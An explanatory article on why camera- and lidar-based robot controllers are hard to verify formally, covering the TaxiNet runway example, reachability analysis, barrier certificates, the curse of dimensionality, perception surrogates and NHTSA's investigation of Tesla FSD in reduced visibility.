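# Why vision-based robot controllers are hard to verify

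## What a vision-based controller is and where robots use one

A vision-based controller is a computer program that sets a robot's actions from camera images or from point clouds, the three-dimensional scans that laser sensors produce. Self-driving cars use them, as do many drones, a growing number of robot arms and humanoids, and a few experimental aircraft that taxi without a pilot's help. The controller nearly always processes the images or scans with a neural network, a very large formula whose coefficients, called parameters, are set by training on examples.

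Engineers can often verify a machine without cameras, which means proving that nothing dangerous will happen. They take one equation for how the machine moves and another for how its controller responds in each situation, and show that the two together never lead to a crash. If the controller relies on a camera, they can't write the second equation, because the controller's response depends on the image, and nobody can write down what image the camera will produce at a given place and time. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to produce such proofs for vision-based systems. It lists the neural networks themselves among the obstacles, because some have billions of parameters, slight changes in the surroundings can alter their output, and there is no formal statement of what a correct output would be.

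### State, observation and closed loop

The state of a robot is the short list of numbers that fixes how it will move under a given action. For a car on a flat road, position, heading and speed will usually do. The observation is what the sensor delivers while the robot is in that state. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, write the link between the two as a function,

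I = S(x, E),

where x is the state, I is the resulting image, and E covers everything outside the robot's motion that affects the picture, such as walls, weather, the time of day and the settings of the camera. S is the sensor map. The controller is a second function, which takes the observation and returns an action, for instance a turn rate or a motor torque.

Together they form a closed loop. The state and the surroundings determine the image, the image determines the action, and the action changes the state, which leads to a new image. In recent Tesla cars the cycle repeats about 36 times a second (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Because of this feedback, the controller may correct for a misread image after the next image arrives, or the error may carry the robot somewhere unusual, where the images look less like the training examples and the next misreading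 is worse.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the loop an exact form by advancing it in short time steps. In slightly simplified notation, one step reads

next state = s + δ · (F(s) + B·u(S(s, ξ)) + ε).

Here s is the current state and δ is the length of the step. F(s) is the motion without any control, u is the controller, and B converts the controller's action into motion. ε stands for small disturbances such as gusts, and ξ stands for the lighting, the weather and anything else that changes the image while the robot stays where it is.

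Most proofs about neural controllers cover a special case of this formula in which S passes the state on unchanged, so the controller receives exact positions and speeds and ξ drops out. With a camera, the observation contains far more numbers than the state, ξ affects the observation at every step, and S has no formula. Akinwande and colleagues describe this vision-based case as still largely open in 2026.

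A safety requirement defines an unsafe set, the states the robot must never reach. For an indoor robot, these might be all positions inside a wall, and for an aircraft on the ground, all positions off the runway.

### Images and point clouds as data

An ordinary colour image is a rectangular grid of pixels, each with three numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue (hence "RGB"). The numbers usually run from 0 to 255. An image 360 pixels wide and 200 high consists of 360 × 200 × 3 = 216,000 numbers in a fixed order. None of them is a distance or the name of an object. A white pixel may belong to a painted line, a cloud or a patch of glare, and a program can tell which only from the surrounding pixels. Moving the camera a few centimetres changes thousands of the numbers.

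A point cloud is a list of points in space. Each point has three coordinates relative to the sensor, and often a fourth number for the strength of the returning signal. Point clouds usually come from a lidar, a laser scanner that sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. They record distance directly but not colour. The length of the list varies because some pulses never return, and the order of the points doesn't matter. A depth camera produces a pixel grid, as an ordinary camera does, but each pixel holds a distance, and a short calculation turns the grid into a point cloud.

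### Three ways to build the controller

In the oldest design, a network estimates the state from the image, and a conventional controller, often a line or two of algebra, computes the action from that estimate. Mitra and colleagues draw such a system as a loop of four components (sensor, perception network, controller, and the dynamics of the physical machine) and note that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance resemble it. Larger versions have more stages. The classical self-driving car, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, locates itself on a map, detects the objects around it, predicts where they will go, plans a path and then steers. This design appeals to anyone attempting a proof because the estimated state, such as the distance from the centreline, has a true value. An engineer can therefore measure how far the estimate is off and analyse the controller with conventional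 tools.

An end-to-end network maps images directly to steering angles and accelerations, and training adjusts the whole network at once. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the idea to a 2004 system called DAVE and a 2016 successor from the chip maker NVIDIA, which learned to steer from a camera but coped only with simple roads. Today's versions usually learn in two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns from footage of human driving to match what the driver did. Such footage contains few rare situations, and drivers respond to them inconsistently, so a second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the network drives through difficult cases, many of them simulated, and earns reward for wide safety margins, smooth motion and few human interventions. The internal numbers of the finished network need not correspond to any physical quantity, so an engineer cannot check whether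 a position estimate was right, only whether the car stayed out of the unsafe set.

A vision-language-action model takes a written instruction, like "put the cup on the shelf", as well as images, and returns motor commands. Taking instructions makes the robot far more flexible but also makes it harder to specify what the robot should do, because the correct action in front of the same cup depends on the instruction. Developers typically start from a network that already relates pictures to text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. NVIDIA's GR00T, for example, is a vision-language-action model for humanoid robots. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it is trained on recordings of human movement, simulated episodes and demonstrations on physical robots, and a customer then adapts it to a particular machine and task.

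Real products mix these designs. Chakraborty and Bansal's definition of a controller deliberately covers a learned route planner that sends its suggestions to a conventional trajectory optimiser. NVIDIA's system for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network beside a rule-based driving program. An evaluator measures confidence and switches control to the rule-based program when confidence falls. How much safety this adds depends on whether the measured confidence falls when the images are bad.

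### TaxiNet: an aircraft that taxis by camera

Researchers in this field often use the same example, an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway using a single camera. Variants of this example, known as TaxiNet, appear in many of the case studies that Mitra and colleagues collect. In Chakraborty and Bansal's version, the aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, rolling along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in the flight simulator X-Plane.

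Three numbers make up its state. The crosstrack error p is its sideways distance from the centreline in metres, the downtrack position y is its distance along the runway, and the heading error h is the angle in degrees between its nose and the centreline. The speed stays at 5 metres per second. The motion then follows from school trigonometry:

- p changes at the rate 5 · sin(h)
- y changes at the rate 5 · cos(h)
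- h changes at the rate u, the turn rate that the controller commands

(Chakraborty and Bansal print the sine and cosine the other way round. With heading measured from the centreline, an aircraft that points straight ahead must have no sideways speed, so the sine belongs with p.)

A camera on the right wing supplies an RGB image of 360 by 200 pixels, the 216,000 numbers worked out above. A convolutional network, a type that scans an image for local patterns, turns them into two estimates, p̂ for the crosstrack error and ĥ for the heading error. The steering law is one line:

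u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 ĥ).

Suppose the aircraft is 2 m off the centreline and parallel to it, and the estimates are exact. The expression in brackets is −1.48. If that is in degrees and the result is in radians per second, the aircraft turns back toward the line at about 1.5 degrees a second. As it turns, the heading term grows with the opposite sign. The two terms cancel at about 3.4 degrees inward, and the turn stops. The aircraft approaches the line at a shallow angle and straightens out as it arrives.

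The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, so the unsafe set contains every state in which |p| ≥ 10. Mitra and colleagues state the same kind of requirement as a bound on crosstrack error.

TaxiNet is a useful example because almost everything in it is simple. The motion takes three short equations and the steering law takes one. The network is long, but it is a definite formula for any given image. The difficulty comes from the camera and the size of the network. TaxiNet is otherwise an easy test, so a proof method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a city street. The aircraft moves at the speed of a slow cyclist, nothing else is on the runway, and the network was trained on images from the same simulator in which Chakraborty and Bansal examine it.

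### When a wrong output becomes a system failure

TaxiNet's steering law determines how far a given network error moves the aircraft, and only some errors take it off the runway. If the network misplaces the aircraft by a constant 3 m but gets the heading right, the law keeps correcting until its inputs cancel. The aircraft then settles parallel to the centreline and 3 m to one side of it, with 7 m to spare. A constant error of 11 m would steer it off the runway. A steady heading error shifts the path by 0.44/0.74, or roughly 0.6 m, per degree, so an error of 10 degrees shifts it by about 6 m and the aircraft stays on the runway.

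The harm from an estimation error depends as much on where the aircraft is as on the size of the error. If the nose points 10 degrees outward and the network outputs zero for both errors for two seconds, the steering law commands no turn. The aircraft drifts sideways at 5 · sin(10°), about 0.87 metres per second, and covers 1.7 m before the estimates recover. If it started on the centreline, the controller can correct the drift using the next few images, but if it started 9 m out, it is off the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which the same misprediction can be catastrophic beside a wall and harmless in an empty hallway.

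This is why a high accuracy score for the network alone is weak evidence that the robot is safe. The score averages over images, but whether the robot crashes depends on where errors occur and in what order. A network can score well even if its errors cluster in the most dangerous places, as in TaxiNet, where Chakraborty and Bansal found unusually large errors near the runway's edge. A network with mediocre accuracy can also be safe if its errors are brief or occur where the robot has room to recover.

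Engineers can test or verify the system as a whole. Testing means running it, in a simulator or on the tarmac, and recording the outcome, which only shows how it behaved in those runs. Verification establishes a claim about every possible run of a mathematical model of the system. Mitra and colleagues state the taxiing requirement in both an absolute and a probabilistic form. The probabilistic form requires calculating the probability that the crosstrack error ever exceeds the limit. For both forms, engineers get the answer by analysing the model and don't use trial runs directly.

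Testing works on complete, full-sized systems, as Mitra and colleagues acknowledge, but it guarantees nothing about the next run. A proof provides a guarantee, but it applies to the physical robot only as far as the model of the camera and scene is accurate, a condition that Akinwande and colleagues attach to their own results.

Fleet statistics are the largest-scale form of testing, but their results can depend heavily on the comparison chosen. Tesla publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches. Nebot and Berrio Perez reproduce Tesla's figures of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged and about 0.7 million for a United States benchmark, a ratio of roughly seven. The benchmark includes many old cars without any safety technology. When the comparison is with Teslas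 that people drive by hand with the safety features on, the ratio falls to 1.7. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the figures indicative and ask for adjustments for who uses the system, where and in what conditions. Even after any adjustment, the figures would still describe a network together with a person ready to take over, on the roads and in the weather that this fleet happened to meet.

### How far use has spread

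Driving has the most figures available. Tesla's version 12 of FSD, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network from camera to steering, and Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that version 14 is roughly 30 times the size of version 12. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) gives the company's count of active subscriptions, which includes outright purchases but not free trials. The count rose from 1.04 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.28 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.74 million in the third, an increase of about two thirds in a year. Tesla produces the count itself, and a milestone in the pay award of its chief executive, Elon Musk, is tied to it. The count also does not measure how often subscribers switch the system on.

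Cars without a human driver are much rarer. Waymo opened its ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, and Tesla followed in June with a small fleet and a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a file on a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. That file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), estimates that there are 1,000 of them. Some are Cybercabs, which began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A supervising driver can take over when a bad image causes a camera-based controller to make a mistake, but a passenger in a Cybercab cannot, because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

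Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* describes the Cybercab as driving on camera data alone, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. A car with an end-to-end network can also carry sensors other than cameras. The car maker Rivian trains an end-to-end model for a planned vehicle with 11 cameras, one lidar and five radars. In March 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez expected Rivian and Mercedes-Benz to bring supervised systems of this type to market within the year.

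Outside of road vehicles, the evidence shows what vision-based controllers are used for more than how many are in use. Akinwande and colleagues list aerial navigation and humanoid robots, along with driving, as safety-critical fields where neural feedback systems are spreading. The case studies in Mitra and colleagues' survey include drones that land using cameras, aircraft that fly in formation, and agricultural robots that keep to their lane.

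Vision-language-action models are mainly used for handling objects, but there is little public information about this use. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that by 2025 Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, which shares parts of its camera system with FSD, was doing quality inspection and light assembly in the company's factory in Fremont, California. They cite no source for this and don't say how many robots were involved. They describe how GR00T is trained and what it is meant to achieve, but not how many robots use it.

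### Why designers choose cameras

The first reason to use cameras is cost. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite estimates that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs about ten times as much as that on a comparably capable Tesla, which limits how fast Waymo can add cars. Cameras also suit small drones, where weight and battery life are limited, because a camera weighs a few grams and draws little power.

Cameras also record details that are missing from the geometry of a laser scan's point cloud, such as the colour of a traffic light, the text on a sign and the brake lights of the car ahead. They provide training data at little extra cost, because every customer's car can record what the road looked like and what the driver did, and imitation learning needs that pairing.

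Musk argues more generally that people drive with their eyes, so a car can too. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* compares this argument with the case for radar. Radio waves pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light, and glare from a low sun does not blind radar. The comparison with human eyes also shows only that images can contain enough information for driving on most days. It doesn't show whether a particular network extracts that information, or what the car does when it is missing.

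### The federal investigation of FSD in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis the same day, and the estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754.

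In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect degraded camera images and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software is defective. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed common conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

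The state of the closed loop was ordinary, with one car in front of another. But the conditions ξ had changed, so the image no longer showed what the controller needed, and the controller kept computing actions from it. The safeguard has the same weakness because it must also use the images to determine that they are inadequate.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it filed its report on a fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. These figures don't give a crash rate, because nobody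 has published how many miles FSD has driven in glare or fog. Opening an engineering analysis does not mean NHTSA has found a defect, though Transport Topics notes that the step could give the agency the basis for seeking a recall.

NHTSA set out its questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter dated 2 July 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) highlights the demand for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which bears on the decision to remove radar. Answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for some of them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

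## What classical safety analysis needs to know about a system

Classical safety analysis calculates with whole sets of a system's states, whereas crash reports like those NHTSA collected describe single runs. The information required about the controller depends on how the analysis does this calculation.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

The analysis starts from the unsafe set, which for TaxiNet contains every state with |p| ≥ 10. An engineer can then work forwards or backwards in time.

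Working forwards, the engineer chooses a set of starting states and computes the forward reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given later time. If no forward reachable set during the period overlaps the unsafe set, no run from those starting states fails. The exact sets usually have awkward shapes, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and usually some impossible ones. This keeps the method sound relative to the model it analyses, meaning that it never declares an unsafe model safe. But if the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the system may still be safe, so the tool can only return "unknown".

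Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and finds the states that lead into it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two versions of the result. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system is in the unsafe set at the end of the period, while the backward reachable tube contains those from which it enters the unsafe set at any time during the period. Safety analysis uses the tube because an aircraft that rolls off the runway has failed even if it returns before the period ends.

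The tube also depends on the steering the analysis assumes. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. The tube contains the states from which one aircraft can't prevent a violation, even with the best steering, if the other behaves as badly as possible. For a finished controller, the tube contains every state from which that controller fails, including states from which a better one would have recovered.

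### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability step by step

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the backward reachable tube for nonlinear equations of motion and unsafe sets of any shape. Let x be the state and u(x) the controller's action in that state. The state changes at the rate f(x, u(x)), where f denotes the equations of motion. For TaxiNet, these are the three equations for p, y and h.

The calculation begins with the signed distance l(x) from the state to the unsafe set. It is positive outside the unsafe set, zero on its edge and negative inside. For TaxiNet,

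l(x) = 10 − |p|.

The current distance is a poor measure of danger, because an aircraft can be on the runway and about to leave it. The value function V(x, t) therefore gives the smallest signed distance along the whole trajectory that starts in state x at time t and ends at a final time T:

V(x, t) = the minimum of l(x(τ)) over all times τ from t to T.

Suppose TaxiNet's estimates are exact and the nose points 20 degrees outward. An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline drifts out to about 9.4 m before the controller turns it back, so its value is about 0.6 m. One that starts at 9.5 m drifts out to about 10.8 m, so its value is about −0.8 m. Both start on the runway, but the one at 9.5 m is already in the tube.

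Simulating every trajectory separately would be slow. It is also unnecessary, because values at neighbouring times are related. Over a short time δ, the smallest distance from now on is either the distance now or the smallest distance from the next state on:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x + δ·f(x, u(x)), t + δ) }.

For small δ, the last term equals V(x, t) + δ·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u(x))). Here ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time, and ∇V lists how steeply V changes with each state variable. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and shrinking δ to zero leads to the equation that Chakraborty and Bansal solve:

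min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u(x)), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

This is a variational inequality. In every state, neither of the two expressions is negative and at least one is zero. If the closest approach to the unsafe set still lies ahead, ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f is zero, so V stays constant along the robot's path. If the robot is at its closest approach now, V equals l.

A computer solves the equation backwards from the final time. It divides the range of each state variable into evenly spaced values to form a grid, and computes the controller's action at every grid point. At time T it sets V equal to l everywhere. It then works backwards in short time steps. At each step, for every grid point, it uses neighbouring points to estimate V at the state the robot would move to, and sets V at the grid point to the smaller of that estimate and l. Once the steps cover the whole period, the tube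 consists of all states where V is zero or negative.

Chakraborty and Bansal's grid for TaxiNet covers 22 m of width, 150 m of runway and 56 degrees of heading, with 101 points in each dimension. Neighbouring points are therefore 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading. The values computed on the grid are numerical estimates, and a finer grid makes them more accurate.

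To account for gusts in the same equation, the computer replaces ∇V·f with its smallest value over all the gusts the engineer allows for, which means assuming the worst gust at every moment. If the engineer has not yet chosen a controller, the computer also takes the largest value over the available actions, and the solution gives the safest action in each state as well as the tube.

### Barrier certificates

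The main alternative to computing a reachable set is to prove safety with a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and that never increases as the system moves. B therefore never becomes positive during a run, so the system can never enter an unsafe state.

TaxiNet has a simple one if its estimates are exact and the angles are small enough to replace the sine and the tangent with the angles themselves. With h in radians, p changes at the rate 5h and h changes at the rate −0.013p − 0.44h. The 0.013 is TaxiNet's coefficient of 0.74 converted from degrees to radians, and Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the same figure. Now take

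B = 0.013p² + 5h² − 1.2.

In the unsafe set p² is at least 100, so B is at least 0.1. As the aircraft moves, B changes at the rate 0.13ph − 0.13ph − 4.4h², which is never positive. In this simplified model, every aircraft that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore stays on the runway forever. The proof takes a few lines and requires no grid, but it doesn't cover every safe starting state. The aircraft 8 m out with its nose 20 degrees outward stays on the runway, but its B is about 0.24, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

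Finding B is the hard part. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on verifying learned controllers, B can be a neural network trained alongside the controller. A program then checks the conditions over a region of states, splitting the region into smaller boxes wherever the check is inconclusive. Lin and colleagues argue that constructing a barrier and showing that it works across the whole state space remain key weaknesses of such methods. A barrier certificate also depends on the action in each state, because u(x) appears in the expression for B's rate of change.

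### The curse of dimensionality

Each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points. TaxiNet's three variables at 101 points each give 101³, or 1.03 million, points. Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed a wheeled indoor robot with five state variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. They used a coarser grid, with 51 points for each position variable and 21 for each of the others, but it still had 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 = 24.1 million points.

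A standard model of a drone has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A grid with 21 points per variable has 21¹², or about 7 × 10¹⁵, points. Storing one four-byte number for every point would take about 29 petabytes. Lin and colleagues solved a TaxiNet grid of 1.03 million points in two seconds or less on one graphics card. At the same speed per point, the drone grid would take more than 400 years.

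This growth is known as the curse of dimensionality, and it limits grid methods to systems with few state variables. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the limit at about five, and *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022) puts it at four on a standard computer.

Engineers can analyze systems with more state variables if the equations of motion separate into smaller groups, because they can solve each group on its own small grid and combine the results. Bansal and colleagues report computing tubes this way for drone models with six and ten state variables. When the equations do not separate cleanly, engineers can treat some state variables as disturbances, which keeps the result sound but makes the tube larger than it should be. A finished vision-based controller makes separation harder because its action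 may depend on every state variable that affects the image, which would couple the groups again.

### Known motion and a known action

The engineer must know the equations of motion as well as a short list of state variables. The equations can include gusts or a slippery surface if the engineer can state how large these effects may become. Bansal and colleagues also require the equations to be regular enough that a starting state and a sequence of actions determine exactly one trajectory. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the computed tube may be too small.

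The analysis also requires the controller's action, u(x), in every state x. Lin and colleagues point out that in the standard form of the theory, the controller has perfect information about the state. How much the engineer must know about u(x) depends on the method. A grid solver uses the action only at the grid points, so a list of values is enough to approximate the tube. A forward method that follows whole sets, or a program that checks a barrier certificate over a region, has to establish limits on the action across all the states in between, so it needs a formula for u(x) or at least a guaranteed bound.

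### Networks that receive the state directly

A neural network that takes the state as input meets this requirement because it has a complete formula that a program can calculate with, even if that formula contains thousands of coefficients. But relatively few proofs about robots include a learned component. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found 31 that included one.

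Most tools for such networks work forwards from a box of possible states. They bound the actions that the network can return for those states, move the box through the equations of motion for one control period, enclose the result in a simple shape and repeat. Each enclosure adds some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step carries them along, so the computed set can grow even while the real trajectories converge. Verisig, POLAR and NNV are well-known tools of this kind and differ mainly in the shapes they use. Verisig and POLAR use polynomials with an error margin, while NNV uses a flexible type of polytope called a star set.

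An annual competition tracks what the tools can do. In the 2026 round, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report results for four tools on 12 benchmark systems. Here are the times, in seconds, that three of the tools took to complete a proof on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
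| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Drone reaching and holding a height | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, entered fewer benchmarks and analysed a variant in which the network acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

Two tools using a forward method completed a proof for the drone, whose 12 state variables are far too many for an ordinary grid. They could do so because they followed one set of starting states instead of covering every possible state. Loose sets still limit these tools. CROWN-Reach had to split the drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could finish only after its developers made the starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

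The number of state variables doesn't predict which problems are hard. The docking problem has only four, and its simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows until it is too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

None of the competition's networks has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The tools could verify, or show to be unsafe, nearly the same systems in 2026 as in 2025. The main advance was speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one proof from 232 seconds to 66.

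Lin and colleagues measured the looseness by comparing their own grid method with NNV 2.0. Both computed backward reachable tubes for a three-state rover with the same small network and the same limits on the error in its estimated position and heading. NNV's tube was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's over half a second, and the ratio grew to 3.2 over two and a half seconds. The comparison favours the grid method, since grids work best on systems this small and Lin and colleagues were testing their own method.

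### Whether images have too many dimensions

A common explanation for the lack of proofs about vision-based controllers is that images have too many dimensions. The competition's networks receive at most 12 numbers as input, while TaxiNet's receives 216,000. Chakraborty and Bansal write, for instance, that closed-loop methods for state-based controllers do not scale to high-dimensional vision-based ones, but they also name the lack of a sensor model as an obstacle.

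Image size does not explain why vision-based controllers are hard for grid methods, because the grid has one axis for each state variable and none for the pixels. The controller's action is u(S(x, E)), where S is the sensor map, x is the state and E is the surroundings. If E stays fixed, the action depends only on x. With a 4K camera, each image would contain about 25 million numbers, but TaxiNet would still have three state variables and the same 1.03 million grid points. The larger image would only make the action slower to compute at each point.

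Chakraborty and Bansal's running times fit this account. They used a simulator to produce an image at every grid point, and the full analysis took about 6.5 hours for TaxiNet and 6.5 days for the indoor robot, or about 0.023 seconds per grid point in both cases. The indoor robot's images were smaller, but its analysis took 24 times as long because its grid had 23 times as many points.

With a camera in the loop, there is no longer a formula for the action, because S has none. An engineer can use a simulator to find the action at any chosen state, but this does not bound the action at the states in between. Forward methods and barrier certificates both require such a bound.

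The number of pixels matters if an engineer tries to avoid S by proving something about every image within a given range. The program must then bound the network's output over a set with 216,000 dimensions. This makes the network harder to analyze, but the aircraft's motion still has three state variables.

The explanation becomes literally true for a controller that remembers past images. A system's state must include everything that determines its future behavior, including any stored information that affects the next action. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) distinguishes stateless controllers, which compute the action from the current input alone, from stateful ones, which also use an internal state. Many conventional controllers without cameras also have memory, in the form of a running total of past errors, but this adds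 just one state variable. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from each step to the next, and each number is a state variable. If TaxiNet used a recurrent network with 64 such numbers, the system would have 67 state variables, and a grid with only two points per axis would have about 1.5 × 10²⁰ points.

Designers have good reason to add memory because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. A simple form of memory gives the network the latest image and the three before it. For TaxiNet, the stored images would add 648,000 numbers to the state. If the surroundings stay fixed, each stored image depends only on where the aircraft was when the camera took it, so the three earlier states can replace the three images. The total is then 12 state variables, the same as for the drone, but the engineer must know S to reconstruct the images from those states. A recurrent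 network generally doesn't allow this reduction, because its memory can depend on every image since the start of the run.

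## The missing equation from robot state to image

The sensor map S has no usable formula, so researchers replace it in their proofs with a perception surrogate. This is a model that produces images from states and is simple enough that a verification program can bound its outputs.

### Why physics does not supply the formula

Physics describes how an image forms. Geometry determines which surface lies behind each pixel. The material of that surface and the light falling on it determine how much light travels towards the camera, so wet asphalt looks different from dry asphalt under the same sky. Fog and dust scatter some of the light on the way. Inside the camera, the lens blurs the image, the exposure control rescales its brightness, and the electronics add noise and round each pixel value to one of 256 levels.

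These equations are hard to use because they require the shape, material and lighting of everything in view, and nobody has such a description of a road that the car has not yet driven. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, illustrate this with a simple requirement that a network should recognise every image with a car five metres ahead. To state it mathematically, an engineer would have to define that set of images, which depends on the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, for a taxiing aircraft, the engineer would have to define which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

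A simulator has a complete description of its own scene, so its rendering program is an exact S for that scene. But the program has to find the nearest of many thousands of surfaces for each pixel. If the camera moves by a millimetre, a pixel at the edge of a painted line may jump from grey to white, and a verifier would have to account for every such jump to bound the pixel over a range of positions. Researchers therefore mostly use simulators to produce example images and then fit a simpler model to them. The model must be rich enough to show the variation the robot will meet and compact enough for a verifier to analyse, and Akinwande and colleagues note that these requirements often conflict.

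### Cameras built from geometry

If the scene is simple, an engineer can write the surrogate by hand. The usual starting point is the ideal pinhole camera. A point X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead appears at

column = f · X / Z, row = f · Y / Z,

counted in pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a runway light 20 m to the side appears 20 pixels from the centre when it is 1,000 m ahead and 40 pixels from the centre when it is 500 m ahead.

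*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this formula to an aircraft that lands using a camera. The state consists of the aircraft's pitch angle, sideways position, altitude and position along the runway. The runway consists of two line segments, and a pixel is 1 if it shows a point on either of them and 0 otherwise.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry turn this camera into a neural network whose weights they set by hand. They use only ReLU units because verification tools handle them well. These units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. But a ReLU network can represent only functions made of straight pieces, and the division by Z is curved, so they describe the aircraft's state in new coordinates that remove part of the curvature. The camera network feeds its image to the controller, and together they form one network that takes the state and returns the action.

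For the proof, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the range of states into small regions. The equations of motion determine which actions are acceptable in each region, and an existing verifier checks that the joined network returns only those. They tried this on a controller they had trained by imitation learning.

The argument for using geometry is that earlier surrogates had only passed tests on samples, with no guarantee for the states in between. The pinhole formula covers every state, but it describes an ideal camera whose image contains only two bright lines. It omits haze, shadows, tyre marks and lens flare, which a controller for real runway images would have to handle.

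Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, handle scenes with several moving parts. They cut the scene into elements and give each one a mask α, which is 1 where the element covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. For one element in front of a background,

pixel = α · element + (1 − α) · background.

With more elements, the same blending continues from back to front. One test system is the Acrobot, an arm with two links. The picture of the first link rotates with the first joint, while that of the second rotates with the second joint and also shifts, because that link hangs from the end of the first.

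Suppose the first joint is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second between 10 and 13 degrees. The tool DeepG computes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel of each link, as linear functions of that link's rotation and shift. A second program blends these limits into limits for the whole image and passes them through the controller and the equations of motion. The result is an over-approximation of the possible next states, from which the calculation can start again.

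Estornell and colleagues tested this on three tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simple control problems, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image for one time step took 4 seconds for a pendulum and 26 seconds for the Acrobot. The computed sets remained useful for several steps and then widened. The Acrobot's sets widened fastest with the largest images, but each image size needed its own controller, so the cause may be the controller's behaviour rather than the number of pixels.

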